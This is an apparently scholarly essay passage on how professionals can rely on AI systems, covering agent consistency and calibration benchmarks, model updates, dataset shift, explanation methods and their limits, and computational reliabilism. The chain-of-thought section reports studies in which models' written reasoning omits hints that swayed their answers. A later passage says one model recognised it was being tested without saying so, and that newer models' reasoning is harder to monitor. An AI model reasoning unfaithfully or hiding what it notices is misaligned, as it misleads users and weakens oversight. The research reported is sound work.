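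Outcome consistency on GAIA ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. At these scores, an agent that was equally steady on all tasks would get its usual result, success or failure, on roughly 88 to 96 per cent of runs. One of the agents that scored 0.84 solved only 12.9 per cent of the tasks. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a problem in more ways.

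Tool failures did little harm to most agents, but rewording the tasks did more, especially on GAIA. The five agents that solved more than 60 per cent of GAIA's tasks lost between 4 and 23 per cent of their accuracy when the tasks were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a reworded request to the airline still leads to one of a few valid actions, while a slightly different reading of an open question can lead the agent to a different search.

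Calibration improved clearly in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. On GAIA, the average gap between confidence and success ranged from 3 percentage points for the best agent to 62 for the worst. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate of the fifteen agents on GAIA solved 79.2 per cent of the tasks but had the lowest discrimination, 0.57, so its confidence gave users the least guidance about which answers were wrong. An agent that solved only a third of the tasks reached 0.80.

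OpenAI's models show the improvement on τ-bench. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 60.3 per cent, a calibration error of 0.27 and a discrimination of 0.57. For the later GPT-5.5, Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 79.5 per cent, 0.11 and 0.72. But GPT-5.5's Brier score of 0.156 (shown by Princeton as 1 minus the score, or 0.844) was only slightly better than the $0.795 \times 0.205 \approx 0.163$ that a system with the same accuracy would have scored by always reporting 79.5 per cent confidence. On GAIA, the scores for GPT-5.5 on Princeton's *Agent* page imply a wider margin, about 0.20 against 0.23.

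These numbers are less precise than they look. GPT-5.5's discrimination on τ-bench was estimated from five runs on each of 26 tasks. Fewer than thirty of those runs failed, many of them probably on the same few tasks. The team also tried only one agent program per benchmark, and the same model could behave differently in another program. Mistakes in the answer key also affect measured calibration, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when it is marked wrong. Calibration improved noticeably when the team dropped the faulty tasks.

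In *New Paper*, an essay on the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that accuracy in unsupervised, high-stakes work would have to reach somewhere between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent before unpredictable errors stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. A professional who reviews the output herself can accept lower accuracy, but she will find it easier to review well if she knows where errors are likely.

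### Results from newer models

The newest models in the Princeton study are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and their developers have all since released stronger ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, most of them released after July 2026, on easy questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

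The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of single answers right, but their chance of answering all four variants correctly four times in a row averaged only 85.8 per cent. Kelly and colleagues present the difference as a hidden lack of reliability. But the failures must be concentrated in some of the groups of variants, because a model with 97 per cent accuracy and independent errors would get all sixteen answers right only $0.97^{16} \approx 61$ per cent of the time, much less than the actual figure. Across all 18 models, 73 per cent of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, so a user who checked what a model said about pictures would catch a good share of its mistakes.

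The test exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions, because it includes only questions that at least one of several slightly older models answered incorrectly. Individual human raters also made mistakes, answering 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly.

The newest models remain erratic on difficult work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 100 programming tasks chosen for their difficulty. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full marks on all five runs.

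Newer and more accurate models are not always better calibrated. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of 300 questions correctly than an open 32-billion-parameter model, but its calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 against 0.125). *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested agreement between repeated answers as a substitute for stated confidence. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 48 hard science questions ten times each. Its answers agreed 94 per cent of the time on average, but the majority answer was right on only 58 per cent of the questions. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent but got about two more questions right. In the Princeton study, Opus 4.7 was the only model that consistently understated its confidence on GAIA. The same model can therefore appear underconfident or overconfident, depending on the task and the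 signal used to judge its confidence.

Researchers also disagree about how later training affects calibration. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that it has made recent models less overconfident. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that models are often well calibrated after their initial training on text and that later training damages this calibration. Both could be right, because the 2026 paper discusses the probabilities a model assigns to possible outputs, whereas Rabanser and colleagues recorded the number an agent wrote when asked how sure it was.

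According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a model's ratings of its own ability and of the effort a task required usually predicted failure better than its stated confidence did, especially on hard tasks. But Scale Labs found that on questions about the outcomes of scientific experiments, models sometimes did better on those they labelled difficult than on those they labelled easy.

A monitor can have a high discrimination score without being able to tell whether a run is going badly. Several research teams report discrimination of 0.85 to 0.94 for monitors that watch an agent at work and predict whether it will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) separates two abilities that such scores combine, recognising hard tasks and recognising runs that are going badly. A predictor given only the difficulty of each task, with no information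 about the run, scored up to 0.945. When comparing successful and failed runs of the same task, early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55, at or barely above chance. Stopping bad runs early would have been worthwhile only with a score of about 0.84 or above.

A professional could use such a monitor to decide which questions to research herself. But if the system answers a question correctly four times out of five, she could not use the monitor to determine whether the answer she just received was wrong.

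### What people expect of a model

Users mostly predict a system's errors by generalising from what they have seen it do, without any scores. In 2024 Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied this by showing participants how a model had answered one question and asking how it would do on another. They collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. People generalised in consistent ways, much as they would about a person, whom they would expect to be able to do sums after seeing them solve a hard physics problem. Language models did not always fit these expectations. When the stakes were high, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its good answers had led them to trust it on questions it got wrong.

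In a related paper in *Nature* the same year, Zhou and colleagues reported that the questions people found harder were also harder for the models, so human intuition was some guide to their errors. But the larger models still made mistakes at every level of difficulty. These models also declined fewer questions than earlier ones and more often gave plausible wrong answers, which human reviewers frequently accepted.

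The models in both studies are now several generations old. The best models in Kelly and colleagues' test answer nearly all the easy questions correctly, but their remaining errors would still surprise someone who had watched the same models prove theorems.

One response is to replace intuition with measurement. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) proposes measuring a system's level on several abilities, such as memory, perception and reasoning, rating how much of each a task demands, and comparing the two. It likens an AI system to a high jumper. Knowing that she clears any bar up to two metres is more useful than knowing that she has cleared 85 per cent of her attempts, because the two-metre figure lets us predict that she will fail at three metres.

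Psychologists who design exams have long used a similar model. If a test taker has ability $a$ and a question has difficulty $d$ on the same scale, the chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}.$$

A margin of 2 in the test taker's favour gives a success rate of 88 per cent, and the same margin against her gives 12 per cent. A profile of abilities extends this to several scales at once. Unlike a single score, it could describe a model that reasons extremely well but miscounts coffee mugs.

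A professional could use this approach to estimate the risk of a task nobody had tested, though she would get only a probability for tasks of that type. The approach also depends on finding the right abilities to measure and on people correctly rating a task's demands before anyone has tried it.

### When an update moves the errors

Suppose the clerk from the invoice example has learned that her system can't read handwriting. She checks the 100 handwritten invoices, and no errors get through. The provider then releases a version that reads handwriting perfectly and makes only 80 errors, but they are scattered over the other 900 invoices. The clerk still checks only the handwritten ones, so all 80 errors get through. The system's accuracy has risen from 90 to 92 per cent, but the combined accuracy of the system and the clerk has fallen from 100 to 92 per cent.

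Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, reports the findings of a 2019 study of this problem by Bansal and colleagues. People learn through repeated use when to accept a system's advice, and an update can make what they have learned wrong. The human-AI team's performance drops sharply, then recovers as people learn how the new version behaves. In medicine, the drop in performance during relearning would harm patients.

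Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score for updates:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}.$$

In the clerk's case, compatibility is 820 out of 900, or 91 per cent. All of the new version's errors are where she has learned not to look, even though that figure sounds respectable. Developers can train for higher compatibility, but this tends to reduce the gain in accuracy.

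Much of what a user knows about a model may still hold after an update. When Toloka compared Claude Fable 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 reliably solved 45 per cent of the tasks that Opus 4.8 had solved only some of the time, but only 7 per cent of those that Opus 4.8 had always failed. A user who knew which tasks Opus 4.8 could not do would have been right to stay wary of nearly all of them. But Toloka's figures leave out the tasks that Opus 4.8 solved and Fable 5 fails, which are the dangerous ones for that user.

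Hatherley calls it "update opacity" when even experts can't say why a new version of a system answers a question differently from the old one. He imagines a doctor who enters the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after it, and gets two different diagnoses. An update that improves a system on average can make it worse in some cases, so the newer answer isn't always better. But a tired doctor may well assume the latest version is right.

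Human experts also change their minds, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. The usual reply to this comparison is that people can explain themselves. Hatherley adds that one software update can affect millions of decisions at once. Unexplained changes by people also cause trouble. He mentions the shifting advice on protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which confused doctors and reduced their trust in the authorities.

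Providers could publish an "update card" with each version, listing changes in its performance and known weaknesses. Hatherley thinks this would help only a little, because general statistics don't explain why a particular diagnosis changed, and frequent updates would give users too many cards to read. But a card with the note "handwriting fixed, new errors elsewhere" would have helped the clerk a good deal, even though it didn't explain how the system works.

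### Frozen versions and shifting data

A hospital can avoid these problems by refusing updates to a diagnostic model, which preserves what its doctors have learned about it. An unchanged model can still become less accurate because the cases it receives change, which researchers call dataset shift. For example, a new records system may store the same facts in a different format, or wealthier people with different illnesses may move into the neighbourhood.

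Hatherley's most interesting example is a celebrity who announces that she has a rare disease, after which many more people ask their doctors about it. Suppose that a model detects 90 per cent of true cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy patients. If 10 per cent of the patients tested have the disease, the share of positive results that are correct is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 67\%.$$

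If worried but healthy people then come to the clinics and the proportion falls to 2 per cent, the same calculation gives 27 per cent. The model has not changed, but a doctor who had learned that its warnings were usually right would now be wrong about most of them.

An update tends to cause a sudden drop in performance on a known date, so people can be on their guard, whereas dataset shift can go unnoticed for months. This is a reason to freeze a version only if somebody keeps testing it on recent cases, and to replace it when its results get worse. Before switching, a firm can run both versions on a few hundred past cases with known answers and read the ones that only the new version gets wrong. If those cases have something in common, the firm can warn its staff. This method fails where nobody can establish the right answer, as in Hatherley's example of sepsis, for which doctors have no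 agreed definition or test.

Continuous updating, in which the model keeps learning from new cases, responds fastest to shifting data but gives users the least time to learn how the model behaves. If two hospitals each keep training their copy on local patients, the copies will diverge, and a doctor who works at both may get different diagnoses for the same symptoms. For a professional who has to explain her decisions later, a frozen version with regular testing and announced replacements is usually the better choice, unless the data shift too quickly for the tests to keep up.

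She may not have that choice. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers can keep it unchanged, but customers of an online service depend on the provider. In the summer of 2026, Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the newest models in the Princeton study, to help select their questions. They then could not include it in the results because Google had retired it and was sending its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

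## Opacity and the practitioner's understanding

A professional may know how often her system makes mistakes, and on which kinds of cases, without knowing why it gave a particular answer. Most philosophers who write about this kind of opacity start from the work of Paul Humphreys, who studied computer simulations years before deep learning became common.

### What makes a system opaque

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder 2026) quotes Humphreys's 2004 remark that in many simulations "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification." *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti 2026) uses Humphreys's later, stricter definition, under which a process is essentially opaque to a person X at a time t if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of the process's "epistemically relevant elements".

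The definition is relative to a person because the same process can be opaque to one person and clear to another. A payroll program, for example, may be opaque to the accountant who runs it but clear to the programmer who wrote it. The definition is also relative to a time because people learn and their tools improve. The word "relevant" means that X does not need to know details such as the voltage in each transistor.

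Being able to inspect each step of a computation does not always help a practitioner understand the result. Opposing counsel can check any cell of Goldman's spreadsheet and see from its label and formula what it contributes to the result. An engineer can check any single multiplication in a neural network, but she cannot tell from it alone what it contributes to the output. Eric Winsberg's account of climate models fits neural networks better than Humphreys's count of steps does. Winsberg calls climate models opaque because their builders do not always understand which features of a model account for its successes and failures.

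Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016: secrecy, lack of technical training, and the scale and complexity of the system itself. A contract or a court order can end secrecy, and a course or a hired specialist can make up for missing training, but none of these makes a function with a trillion parameters easy to follow. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Its documentation suggests that outsiders could understand the program if they could see it. Ranson faced all three obstacles with Copilot, and study would have removed only his lack of training.

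Kathleen Creel distinguishes three levels of a system that a person might be able to see: the algorithm as a whole, the code that implements it, and a particular run, including its hardware and input data. An auditor with a complete log of Ranson's session would know a great deal about the run but not how the model turns a question into a number. One of the model's designers might understand the algorithm without knowing which web pages the model had retrieved for Ranson.

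Training can be opaque too. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, point out that engineers have full access to the learning process and still do not fully understand it. One puzzle is "grokking", in which a network that memorised its examples long ago suddenly starts to get new ones right. Stein and Raidl compare training to complex systems in nature. Small differences in the starting parameters can grow, as small differences in the starting position of a ball on the ridge of a roof do. Each update also changes the parameters used to calculate the next one, and the whole process depends on the training data. Removing these properties would change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be permanent.

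A doctor seldom needs to know how a network learned. But the learning process helps explain why developers who have recorded every random seed may still be unable to tell a patient why two seeds led to different diagnoses.

### A mole flagged as malignant

Suppose a dermatologist photographs a mole that looks harmless to her, and a neural network flags it as probable melanoma. She might want to understand the network in general, its classification of this mole, or melanoma itself.

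Understanding the network in general includes knowing what data it was trained on and which cases it works for. Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* discusses a real network for this task that outperformed dermatologists on new images but was accurate only on white skin because of a bias in its training data. If the patient has dark skin, knowing this helps the doctor more than any description of the network's layers.

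She needs little else to accept the flag and take a biopsy, because the procedure is minor and a pathologist will examine the tissue. Accepting an all-clear would be riskier, since perhaps nobody would look at the mole again until it had grown.

To reject the flag, she must think it is wrong about this mole, so knowing what produced it would help. Ratti describes "shortcuts", in which a network classifies cancer images by non-medical information in them. Doctors sometimes lay a ruler beside a mole that worries them, and a network could learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer. If she knew that the ruler had triggered the flag, she could dismiss it. Otherwise she, like Herbert, the personnel manager, can't tell whether the flag is an insight or a mistake. She can partly test for this by taking a second photograph without the ruler.

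How a clinician can defend her decision depends on who is asking. A patient who wants to know why he has a scar is asking about melanoma, so she can describe the mole's border and colour, whatever led the network to flag it. If she overruled the flag and the mole turned out to be malignant, a court would ask why. She would have a stronger answer if she could say that the flag disappeared when she took the ruler out of the photograph than if she could say only that the mole looked harmless to her.

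Sullivan compares the melanoma network with one that sorted photographs of faces by sexual orientation. The two used roughly the same method and were about equally opaque. But doctors have plenty of independent evidence that the look of a mole is connected with cancer, while the connection between faces and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. So the melanoma network can add to our understanding of its subject, and the other hardly can. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty", and argues that people should demand more outside evidence and more transparency about the model's inferences when a mistake would do more harm. The demand for transparency may be hard to meet, because patterns extracted from a trained network may not match how it works.

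### Do explanations help?

Developers have tried to meet the demand for transparency with explanation software. For images, it usually produces a heat map, which colours the areas that most influenced the output.

In 2021 Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested the assumption that people do better with a model whose workings they can see. In their experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either how it calculated the price or only the result. Those who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting its prices, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

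Jabbour and colleagues ran a similar test with hospital clinicians, published in JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone. The clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from nine written cases. pslhub's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' own baseline, that systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and that explanations did not reverse this drop.

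Most later studies have found that clinicians like explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies, nearly half of them from 2025. Explanations raised trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and improved decisions in 23 of 34. But many of these studies were weak. The median number of clinicians was ten, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

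The figure for decisions is also hard to interpret. Some of the studies compared explained AI with no AI at all, so the gain may have come from the prediction rather than the explanation. One of the better studies measured the two effects separately. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heat map. The additional gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

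Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a wrong prediction. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they made things worse, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. In one of the studies where explanations made things worse, clinicians followed 86 per cent of the deliberately wrong outputs. In the other, more detailed explanations lowered the accuracy of 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer cases without changing their trust. Both studies where explanations helped used ones designed to slow the reader down or to set out contrasting views.

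*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes further evidence in favour of explanations. In an experiment that varied whether the AI's advice was right, explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. When people see the advice may matter as much as whether it is explained. According to *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, people over-rely on AI less often when they have to form their own judgement before seeing its advice.

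The results may be weak partly because a heat map shows which areas of an image influenced the network's output, but not which features in those areas mattered. If the map highlights the ruler, the dermatologist learns that the network used something other than the mole. If it highlights the mole, as she would expect, she is reassured, but she can't rule out a mistake because the map doesn't show whether the network responded to an irregular border, an odd colour or a stray reflection.

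### When explanations disagree

Different methods can also give different explanations of the same output, even when each is calculated correctly. Suppose that a simple model scores moles by the formula

$$f(b, c) = b + c - bc,$$

where $b$ is how irregular the border is and $c$ how uneven the colour, each from 0 to 1. Either sign alone is enough for the full score of 1. The patient's mole has both, so $b = c = 1$.

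| Method | What it measures | Border | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Change in the score when one sign is removed | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | Change in the score for a tiny change in one sign | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values | Average contribution when the signs are added in every possible order | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing either the irregular border or the uneven colour leaves the score at 1, because the other sign is sufficient. Occlusion, which removes one sign at a time, therefore gives neither any importance, although the score would be 0 without both. The Shapley method, from game theory, gives the full point to whichever sign is added first and averages over both orders, so each sign gets half a point. A doctor who saw only the occlusion result might conclude that the model had ignored both signs.

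An explanation also depends on what "removing" part of a photograph means. The software may paint the part grey, blur it or fill it with healthy skin, and the network may react differently to each, so the resulting explanations may conflict. In 2022 Krishna and colleagues called such conflicts the disagreement problem, and found that practitioners tended to resolve them with ad hoc rules of thumb.

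An explanation can also change between runs even when the model's output stays the same. With 20 image regions, an exact Shapley calculation needs the model's score for $2^{20}$ combinations, which is over a million, so the software usually samples some of the orders at random. If it sampled ten orders for the mole, the border's share would have a standard deviation of about 0.16, so it could easily be 0.7 on one run and 0.4 on the next. With 1,000 orders, the standard deviation falls to 0.016. LIME, another common method, tries random variations of the input and fits a simple model to the results. Ud Din and colleagues list a later version, BayLIME, designed partly to make the explanations more stable.

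A fixed seed makes the explanation repeatable but doesn't prevent selective reporting, so an expert witness should also commit to an explanation method and its settings in advance.

### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should stop trying to explain black-box models used for high-stakes decisions and instead use models that need no separate explanation. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would compute the same function and could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the user doesn't know which ones.

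Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful variables such as age or blood pressure. When many models are nearly as good as the best one (the Rashomon effect), a simple one is fairly likely to be among them. Her best-known example is a short list of rules about age, sex and earlier offences, which predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. A defendant can read such a list and point out the error if the court has miscounted his convictions.

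One can dispute the first step of her argument, because explanations don't have to be perfect to be useful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows the philosopher Will Fleisher in allowing idealised explanations that leave out unimportant causes, much as a map leaves out trees. But unlike someone using a map, the dermatologist does not know even roughly what her heat map leaves out.

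Rudin's approach is harder to apply to photographs, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. One solution is a network that compares parts of an image with typical examples it has learned and can show the doctor which ones matched. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed a study of such a network, in which seeing the matches raised clinicians' confidence in its wrong predictions as well as its right ones. The dermatologist can see that the network matched her patient's mole to an earlier melanoma, but not why. Another design first identifies concepts that doctors already use and then bases its diagnosis on them. That would suit her better, because if the network recorded an uneven colour, she could see that and disagree.

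The apartment experiments showed that people can miss a model's mistakes even when the model is fully readable. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can draft a contract, and professionals use language models for that task.

### Written reasoning from language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This seems to be what a professional needs, because it is in plain language and addresses her own question. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers on the technique and found that 21.7 per cent depended on the written reasoning being a true account of how the model reached its answer. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40 per cent.

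They say such an account is faithful if it meets four conditions. Each step must affect the answer, and the answer must depend on the reasoning. The account must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They admit that the last condition is not strictly necessary, since an account can accurately describe unsound reasoning.

The usual test adds a hint to the question, such as "the answer is C", and checks how often the model mentions the hint in cases where it changed the answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open models and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, so not all language models have rates this low. But the rates depend partly on the scoring. In Young's earlier work, three ways of classifying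 the same answers gave rates that differed by almost 13 percentage points.

In a keyword count, acknowledgements of the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working notes but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. A lawyer who reads only the finished memo would therefore usually miss the hint's influence.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. When a hint pointed to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 74 to 85 per cent of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. If a doctor typed "I think it's pneumonia", a model could repeat her guess and give medical reasons for it without saying that the guess had influenced its answer.

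Afolabi and colleagues also blanked out the reasoning steps one at a time and reran the questions. Blanking out a step changed the answer for only about 10 per cent of the steps, which they take as a sign that much of the reasoning was invented after the answer was reached. That inference is too quick, because a doctor with five good signs of pneumonia would also keep her diagnosis if she lost any one of them. The occlusion test gave both signs of melanoma a score of zero for the same reason.

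Their statement that removing steps helped more often than it harmed is mistaken. They compared the share of wrong answers that a removal corrected with the share of right answers that it spoiled, but ChatGPT had only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones. ChatGPT's published scores imply that a removal corrected about a third of the 8 and spoiled about 5 per cent of the 92, so it spoiled nearly twice as many answers as it corrected.

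*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports a test that avoids the problem of redundant steps by changing medically important facts in the question. In about 73 per cent of these cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer changed. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, kept reasoning about acute mountain sickness after the researchers rewrote the question.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured single steps without altering the question. They restarted a model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is then

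$$A = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text including the step}) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text before it}).$$

In a geometry problem, the model twice wrote a sentence questioning whether it had made an error. The first had no effect, but the second led it to find a wrong sign in the position of a point and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. The two sentences look equally important on the page. Other language models trying to identify the important steps did better than a simple baseline but much worse than the measurements allowed.

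These small models, which were solving mathematics problems, wrote fewer steps that mattered when the problems were easy. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the role of written reasoning to the difficulty of the task. This could explain a strange finding in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), where correct answers to 150 medical questions often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. The model may have been able to reach the correct answers without the reasoning it wrote. If so, the explanations are least informative on the routine questions that a busy professional is most likely to hand over.

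A model's explanation can misdescribe how it reached an answer and still show that the answer is correct. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one. Researchers who traced its internal activity found that it had partly relied on something more like a memorised table of approximate sums. The model gave a false account of its own process, but carrying the one does prove that the total is 95, so anyone can use that method to defend the answer.

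This works less well where the reasons have to be weighed. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's appeals, the same model wrote sound analyses that picked opposite winners. The quality of an analysis therefore doesn't show whether the model chose a side on the merits or because of a hint in the lawyer's question that the analysis doesn't mention. The lawyer can adopt the argument as her own, but she should first ask for the best argument on the other side.

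### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity directly, so they do not have to rely on what it writes about itself. Many of them hoped to work out in full how networks compute their answers, but two leading groups have turned to more limited goals. Google DeepMind's team described its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that Anthropic's team would concentrate on work likely to help with AI safety within about 18 months.

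One of Lindsey's reasons concerns written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models improve, the text that professionals can read may contain less of the reasoning behind an answer.

Anthropic's researchers can now translate some of a language model's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to turn a pattern of activity into a text description, and another to rebuild the pattern from that description. If the rebuilt pattern is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information. Using this method, the researchers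 found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was being tested but did not write this down. They confirmed their findings by other methods because the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more hopeful about understanding whole networks. Researchers had concluded that single neurons mix unrelated ideas, partly because one well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes this mixing to flaws in the design of that early network. After ordinary improvements, with the same size and training data, at least 99 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. This would make the parts of a network much less opaque, but a diagnosis depends on many neurons at once, and a doctor would still need someone to work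 out which ones mattered for her patient.

These methods also require access to the model's internal activity. A hospital that runs an open model can give researchers that access, but a dermatologist or lawyer who subscribes to a closed service would have to ask the provider to investigate.

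## Tested records and checkable answers as substitutes

A doctor who can't tell how a network classified a mole may still be able to find out how often it has been right about similar moles. A mathematician can check a model's proof without knowing how the model found it. If such a record or check is enough for a professional to take responsibility for a result, the second premise of the argument against reliance is false as it stands, because it requires the professional to replicate the result, foresee the tool's errors and understand how the tool reached the result.

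### Judging a system from outside

The best-known defence of relying on a tested record is computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed it for computer simulations, which take far more steps than a person can survey. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman (not the Eric Goldman who criticised Schopf's ruling), who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In his example, a good cup from a reliable espresso machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good, while a good cup from a bad machine was only luck. Durán and Formanek's argument runs roughly as follows:

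1. A person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.
2. Evidence from outside the process, such as tests against measurements, can show that it is reliable even if nobody can survey its steps.
3. She must also have reasons for thinking that this evidence is reliable.
4. So she can be justified in believing the results of an opaque process.

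The third premise departs from Goldman, for whom a belief can be justified even if the believer knows nothing about the reliability of its source. Goldman's view would not have helped Ranson in court, because even if Copilot had been reliable, he could not have answered when the lawyers asked how he knew. The premise also starts a regress, since someone can always ask what supports the evidence for the evidence. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where it ends.

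Durán and Formanek accept four kinds of evidence. The strongest is verification and validation, which test whether a program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match the world. The second is robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in different ways agree, as when epidemiologists compared two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy. The third is the methods' past successes and failures. The fourth is expert knowledge, which is weak evidence by itself because it can be idiosyncratic. Durán and Formanek don't say how to weigh these against one another. Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share errors, as the three models in the appeals experiment may have done.

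Durán, in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types: technical performance, connection with established science, and acceptance after open debate. His example of why performance is not enough is a network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. On about 1,850 identity photographs, it scored an AUROC of 0.954, which measures how well it separated the two groups, though Durán takes the score to mean that about 95 per cent of its classifications were right. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán would reject the system whatever its score, because no accepted theory connects crime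 with the shape of a face.

He contrasts this with BenevolentAI, a system that suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. The suggestion fitted what biologists knew about how the virus enters cells, and other researchers then debated the drug's risks and tested it further. So even the leading defender of reliabilism wants some understanding of the subject, though not of the machine. A professional who cites a system's record should be able to explain why the input could contain information about the answer.

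In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan suspect that the theory assumes what it is meant to provide. A record of success and expert approval are good evidence in a field that has settled how to use such systems. But judges, for example, still disagree about how much weight to give a computer's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend.

### The comparison with drugs

Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. They could justify prescribing it because they knew that it worked. London (2019) draws the parallel with machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. He describes medical knowledge as often "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque", and argues that medicine copes with this by testing treatments carefully. If trials can justify relying on a drug whose mechanism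 nobody knows, it is hard to see why they could never justify relying on a diagnostic network.

Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, accept the comparison as a source of methods but not as a proof. Drugs and networks may both be opaque, but that doesn't mean the same solution works for both. Randomised trials gained their standing in medicine through long practice. Ratti and Zuchowski also point out that a trial always tests a molecule at a certain dose and schedule, in certain patients, for a certain outcome. The further a doctor departs from these conditions, the less she can infer from the trial. For a network, the corresponding conditions include who uses it, on what equipment, with what data and for what purpose. A network that is reliable under test conditions may therefore not be reliable in a new hospital, so somebody has to compare the two settings.

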